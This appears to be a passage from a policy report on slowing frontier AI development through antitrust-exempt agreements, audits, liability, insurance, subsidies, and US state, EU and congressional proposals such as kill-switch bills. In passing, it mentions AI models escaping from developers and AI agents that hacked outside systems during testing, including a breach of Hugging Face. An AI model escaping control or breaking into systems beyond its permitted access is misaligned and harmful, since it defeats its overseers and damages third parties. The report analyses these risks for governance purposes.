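- Developers could use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. But the act leaves out most agreements that restrict what members sell or research on their own, so it suits a shared test better than a shared delay.
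- The government could approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that follow it a defense against antitrust suits. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody has tested whether slowing AI would qualify.
- The Justice Department could write that it doesn't intend to sue. Such a letter wouldn't stop customers from suing, and those who win can collect three times their losses.

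### Checking a rival's promise

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. How easy this is depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit | Who could check it | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Anyone | Use the model internally in the meantime |
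| Computing power in one training run | An auditor with the chip logs | Split the run into parts, or find more efficient methods |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | An auditor who can tell research from work for customers | Label research as something else, or buy more chips |
| A waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Evaluators inside the company | Use an almost identical checkpoint |

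The size of a training run is fairly easy to calculate. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer keeps them 40% busy for 90 days, the run takes about 3 × 10^26 operations. An auditor can check a developer's report against its chip purchases and electricity use, which limit how large the run could have been. Between 2023 and January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations to the government, though not to rivals.

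Such totals don't show how the chips were used. A developer can use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and train the next model, and could switch some between these uses without buying more. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

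An independent auditor would also ease the problem with competition law. Each developer could show the auditor its training plans, and the auditor would tell the others only whether that developer had kept its promise. The auditor has to see internal work early to deter cheating. If checks come every six months, a developer that cheats can gain up to half a year on its rivals before they respond. The companies would have to give up any power to dismiss the auditor or censor its findings.

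### Developers outside the agreement

Neither Microsoft, which builds models, nor any Chinese developer signed the accord. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Suppose the lead is six months and American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese catch up after 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress. The Americans therefore gain six months for safety work, the same as their lead. A gentler or harsher slowdown would also gain them six months.

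The gain would be larger if the followers depended on the leaders. Developers that are behind learn from published methods and can train on the outputs of better models. If the American slowdown also slowed the Chinese developers by a fifth, they would take 20 months to catch up, and the Americans would gain ten months instead of six.

Because of open-weight models, some kinds of restraint become pointless sooner. An agreement among American companies can't keep criminals from using a hacking model that a foreign developer has published, but it would still reduce the risk of a more capable model escaping from a company that signed it.

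How much an agreement without China can achieve therefore depends on how long safety research takes. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. With a six-month lead, even one extra year would require some cooperation from China.

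Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, and joint standards for testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to Cold War limits on missiles. The AI limit would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show what a data center is computing. Amodei also applauded White House steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help contain an escaped model, but it wouldn't slow either country down.

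Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Each month of the pause would shrink the American lead, so the offer to China would need a deadline.

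## Liability, insurance, subsidies and law

A law can bind developers that refuse to sign an agreement, and it can make waiting worthwhile even when no rival waits. The earlier example of a model with a repairable flaw can help compare legal tools. Repairing that model costs its developer $100 million and prevents $450 million of expected harm, so the developer waits to repair it only if *L*, the share of the harm it bears, is above 22%. If nobody can repair the flaw, the developer cancels only if *L* is above 60%.

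Liability raises *L*. Insurance makes the developer pay part of the possible loss in advance, as a premium. Subsidies reduce the $100 million, fines make releasing early more expensive, and a compulsory pause removes the option of releasing early.

### Negligence and strict liability

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). By that test, it is negligent to skip a $100 million delay that would prevent $450 million of expected harm. A developer that expects courts to apply the test correctly will choose the delay.

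Negligence law works less well when a model has a flaw that nobody can fix. Victims would then have to show that releasing the model at all was unreasonable, whereas courts usually ask whether the defendant failed to take a particular precaution. A developer that ran all the usual tests could well win, even if those tests are poor.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Victims don't have to work out what a careful AI company would have done, which outsiders seldom know. The developer has to weigh all the expected harm against its revenue. But revenue is only part of a model's value to the public, so strict liability can deter a developer from releasing a model that would do more good than harm.

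European law is moving towards strict liability. Member states must apply the EU's revised Product Liability Directive from December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use the directive.

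### Harm that a developer can't pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it could cause. If the developer in the example has $4 billion, it can bear at most 40% of a $10 billion loss, which is enough to make it wait for a repair but not to make it cancel. If the victims also have only a 50% chance of winning in court, *L* falls to 20% and the developer releases the model at once.

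The richest developers could pay $10 billion, but not the full cost of a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion in late November 2026. Even if its owners could sell the whole company at that price after it caused a disaster that large, the proceeds would cover only about 6% of the loss.

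Liability deters small companies least, because they have the fewest assets to lose. It may even shift risky work to them. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability raised the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large AI developer could similarly try to avoid liability by giving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets.

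### Punitive damages for near misses

After the worst catastrophes there might be no courts or victims left to bring a case. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging for such risks in advance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model does limited damage in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation. In its simplest form, the award is:

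*P* = *U* × (*D* ÷ *C*)

Here *D* is the compensation in this case, and *C* is the total compensation the developer could have expected to owe, on average, when it went ahead with the model. *U* is the expected harm that no court could make it pay for.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage, so the expected harm *C* is $1 million. It also has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm *U* is $100 million. If the smaller accident happens, the developer owes $100 million in compensation and $100 million × (*U* ÷ *C*), or $10 billion, in punitive damages. Before release, a 1% chance of paying that $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million, which equals the expected catastrophic harm the developer would otherwise have ignored. A precaution that halves both risks is now worth $50.5 million to the developer instead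 of $0.5 million.

Weil would increase the award more the more that precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. A developer whose chatbot gives bad tax advice would therefore face little or no extra penalty, while the Hugging Face breach is the kind of near miss he has in mind.

A court would struggle most to estimate *U*. The award in the example would fall to $1 billion if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and rise to $100 billion if it put the chance at one in 10,000. Experts disagree by at least that much, so a developer couldn't predict what it would owe.

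American law also restricts such awards. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil's scheme would probably need new legislation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court had upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

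A developer that might owe $10 billion for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide one. The proposal would work best alongside a duty to report incidents, protection for employees who reveal them, and heavy penalties for concealment.

### Sharing a bill that one developer can't pay

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer can't fully pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, as estimated by a formula based on figures such as computing power and AI revenue. The proposal follows the American guaranty system for insurance companies, in which the surviving companies cover the policies of one that fails.

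Suppose three equally risky developers have $4 billion each, and one causes $10 billion of harm. It pays $4 billion, and the other two cover the rest by paying $3 billion each. The victims recover everything, but the developer at fault still bears only 40% of the harm, so it has no more reason to be cautious than before. Its rivals, however, now have a financial stake in its decisions. In the earlier example, each rival's expected bill falls from $150 million to $15 million if the developer delays the flawed model until it is repaired. The delay costs the developer $100 million but saves the two rivals an expected $270 million together, so they have good reason to press for it or even pay for it.

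They can do this only if they know about the flaw. Friedman expects developers to negotiate audits and safety standards, share alignment tools and insure each other, and suggests an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may cooperate. The scheme also depends on victims being able to win their cases.

One objection is that a developer will take more risks if its rivals pay part of its damages. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer at fault spend everything it has before anyone else pays, so that it stands to lose as much as it would under ordinary liability. But Friedman hesitates to require this in every case, because a bankrupt developer's staff and models might end up at a less careful company.

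American nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Each reactor's operator insures it for $500 million, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. The operators also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This supports Friedman's expectation that companies sharing a risk will watch each other. But a federal regulator can also shut down their plants, and they compete with each other much less than AI developers do.

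### Proving that the model caused the harm

All of these schemes need evidence of what caused the harm. That evidence was available for the Hugging Face breach because the victim kept detailed records and OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The cause would be much harder to prove for a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot. Victims might have to show that the model gave the attacker help that textbooks and search engines would not, and the developer could argue that the attacker alone was to blame. With an open-weight model, the developer wouldn't even have a record of the conversation.

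A legislature could help by requiring developers to keep records of how their models act, and by making a developer that destroyed or never kept those records prove that it is not liable. It could do less about delay, since a case may take five years, and by then the managers who chose the release date may have sold their shares and left.

### How an insurance premium could price a delay

Suppose a law required the developer in the example to insure against the full $10 billion of harm. An insurer that set premiums equal to the expected loss would charge $500 million for the flawed model and $50 million for the repaired one. The developer would save $450 million in premiums by accepting a delay that cost $100 million. If the law required insurance for only the first $300 million of harm, the saving would be $13.5 million, too little on its own to justify the delay. Compulsory insurance therefore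 has to cover a large part of the possible harm, and the insurer has to be able to tell a repaired model from a flawed one.

Research on underground fuel tanks in the United States suggests that insurance premiums can make companies more careful. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that paid for cleaning up leaks and tank owners had to buy private insurance instead. Insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent. This may not carry over to AI, because leaks happen often enough for insurers to learn which tanks are risky.

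Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. Suppose frontier developers have together operated for 20 company-years without a catastrophe, and that the risk is the same each year. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 14% a year. The fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $1.4 billion. The record also comes from older models, and the next one may be more dangerous.

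AI is also hard to insure because many customers use the same few models. Insurers can cover thousands of houses because only a few burn in any week. But a fault in one popular AI agent could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Insurers have responded mostly by limiting what they cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. WR Berkley's wording would have excluded claims involving almost any use of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

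Other insurers have begun to cover smaller risks. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London offered a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when a chatbot performs worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit of their safety. These policies can reward a business for choosing a reliable model, but they mainly cover faulty service, which customers already care about.

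AI developers have found little insurance cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. When insurers exclude AI risks, a rich developer bears more of the losses from its own accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful, but no insurer inspects its tests before a launch. A government could offer to cover losses above a certain size so that insurers would take on the rest, but it would then have to set a price for the catastrophic cover itself or provide it for free.

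### Tax credits, purchasing and grants

In the example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm makes $55 million more by releasing immediately than by waiting, so a reward for waiting has to be more than $55 million to change its decision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a tax credit that would refund 25% of what companies spend on research into AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (apart from sensitive details) and maintain a public scaling policy. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

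Such a credit would pay for research but not for lost sales. If $20 million of the $100 million cost of delay was spent on research and the rest was lost revenue, the developer would get back at most $5 million, far less than $55 million. A company with no taxable profit would gain nothing that year unless the government paid the credit in cash. The credit could still lead to more safety research between launches, so that fewer models need a long delay.

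*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that even rich developers would respond to a tax credit, because it would change where they assign their next team or cluster of chips. The precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, after which drug companies developed hundreds of treatments for rare diseases they had mostly ignored. But the law also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so we can't attribute all of the increase to its tax credit.

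The main objection is that companies may relabel ordinary work as safety research. More capable models score better on many safety tests, so safety is hard to separate from capability. Arbel proposes audits and thinks developers would gain too little from elaborate cheating to risk their reputations. But relabeling needn't be elaborate. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about a quarter of the research spending companies reported under a Chinese tax scheme was relabeled from other expenses.

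Governments could also reward safety as customers. Arbel suggests giving developers with good safety records priority for public contracts, and giving businesses a tax credit of perhaps 10% on what they spend on certified AI services. Both would reach foreign developers that want to sell in the United States. The developer in the example would wait if it had to finish an approved evaluation to win a contract that brought more than $55 million in profit.

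Governments can also use their purchasing power to punish developers for restraint. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A developer that expects officials to use contracts this way will be less willing to refuse their requests on safety grounds.

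Grants to outside researchers avoid some of these problems, because a government can choose the projects and publish the results. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund such research. Any developer can use the findings, so no developer falls behind its competitors by paying for them. However, £15 million is far less than one developer spends on a training run.

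### When rewards work better than punishments

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed *s*. A developer that skips precautions throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything it has won.

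If *s* is 1.5, two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. They earn more on average only if 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1, so the risk *p* must be below 33%. At higher risks, both would earn more if both were safe. But developers that copy whoever earns most still end up unsafe at risks up to 78%, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Above 78%, disasters are frequent enough that safe development spreads without help.

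Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to influence others. Some punished unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to collaborate or reporting misconduct. Others rewarded safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff to speed them up. In the range from 33% to 78%, punishment usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did, even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender.

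Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver substantially and sped up the recipient much more. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the recipient by 3, developers that reward each other can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 44%. Developers that gave rewards stayed rare, because a safe developer earns more by accepting rewards and giving none, but they helped other safe developers to spread.

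In a model by Han and colleagues, strong punishment held back fast development at risks below 33%, where speed was better for both developers. Rewards did not. The paper therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. The case for rewards is weaker for frontier AI, because the model assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that causes it. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, fast development would be best for everyone only at lower risks, and punishing it would do less harm. The rewards in the model also take the form of extra speed, which a government trying to slow a race may not want to give.

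Whoever enforces the rules needs incentives too. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warned against paying private auditors only for catching unsafe behavior. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $2 million, and catching an unsafe company earns it $10 million. If half of all companies are unsafe, a thorough audit earns $5 million on average. Once companies improve and only a tenth are unsafe, it earns $1 million on average, less than it costs, so the auditor stops looking carefully and companies can start cutting corners again.

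One recommendation is to pay auditors unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have found. Their income then doesn't depend on finding misconduct. But a careless auditor loses money only if somebody discovers what it missed, so the government would have to recheck some audits or plant known faults for auditors to find.

### What state and European laws require

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI developers. The latest details are in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California and New York, the most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by computing power instead.

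| Law | In force | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
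| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn |

Among the states, New York came closest to creating a legal power to stop unsafe AI releases. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations can bring fines of up to $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

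A $1 million fine is about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. In the example, the developer that gains $55 million by not waiting would ignore a $1 million fine even if it were certain. A $1.5 billion fine would outweigh that gain if the chance of having to pay it exceeded about 4%.

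State laws can have some effect despite their small fines, because a developer that breaks its own published framework gives customers, investors and victims evidence to use against it. But a developer can reduce that risk by promising less, since California mainly requires it to follow whatever framework it has written.

The EU has the strongest formal power over the release of AI models, but hasn't yet used it to stop a frontier model. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month over agents that had hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the tests in which such hacks happen, because it exempts research. If they are right, the EU can't prevent accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face breach, even though it can block the sale of a model.

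### Bills that would compel a stop

Congress has considered several bills that go further, but none had become law by early December 2026. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

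Rep. Ted Lieu, who is about to lead the House Democratic caucus, wants his AI kill switch bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would be useful in an emergency, but it does little to reduce a developer's incentive to hurry. A company could still rush its tests and release a model, as long as it could switch the model off. A switch also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

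Two AI bills failed to advance in the Senate in September. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance an AI Emergency Button Act, but another senator objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made the same request for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. A single objection defeats such a request, so neither failure shows how many senators support a compulsory stop.

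Senators had also been negotiating a broader bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

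### Amodei's outline and California's SB 27

Amodei's proposal of November 30 outlines legislation that no member of Congress had introduced by early December. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let an agency block a training run as well as a release. It also includes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next. In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) compares the combination to a license to train. A federal law would mostly set minimum standards that states could exceed, and a developer that complied could still be liable for harm.

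The power to block training until safeguards are ready rewards developers for preparing early, whereas a 90-day waiting period delays careful and careless developers equally. If each blocked month costs $100 million, a developer that starts work on its safeguards four months early can save up to $400 million. The fixed wait is easier to enforce, though, because an inspector only has to check dates, while a block requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

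Amodei's preference for such blocks over limits on computing power also suits his company, which has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and could keep using its chips for other things. The preference may still be right, but legislators would benefit from hearing from people without such commitments.

California could act before Congress. In December 2026 Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would take effect in April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain that the bill covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one very large model. The bill would cap the share of their computing power that goes to frontier research and development. For a set time after a new model's last change, developers could use it to serve customers and do safety work, but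 not to help automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

A cap on research would reduce what each developer gains by racing, because its rivals would be under the same cap. The cap's effect depends partly on whether safety research counts toward it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that restricting developers' resources can raise the risk if it leaves them less to spend on safety.

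### Objections to compulsory pauses

Amodei gives two reasons to fear that regulation will harm innovation. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated tradeoffs, and it is hard to foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. For these reasons, he supported only transparency laws in 2025, but he now thinks the risks are definite enough for binding rules. Rules can still go out of date quickly. In Friedman's example, an audit requirement for models above a certain size would miss a small model that new methods had made dangerous. A legislature can reduce this problem by defining the dangerous ability in the law and letting an agency update the test.

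The thresholds of $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending exempt most small companies, which weakens much of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. But an agency with few experts may still depend on the companies it regulates for knowledge and staff.

Government officials could misuse a power to block models by delaying a company that had criticized them or letting a favored one through. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks that outside testers would examine, and would add protections against favoritism. In a later outline, he asks for a defined administrative process instead of secret decisions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that these protections matter as much as the power itself. A right to appeal to a court would help, provided the model stays blocked until the court decides.

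Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They are replying to some opponents' argument that a pause would hand the lead to China. Like an agreement among American companies, a pause gains time only while Chinese developers are behind.

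Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a vote on a compulsory stop. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
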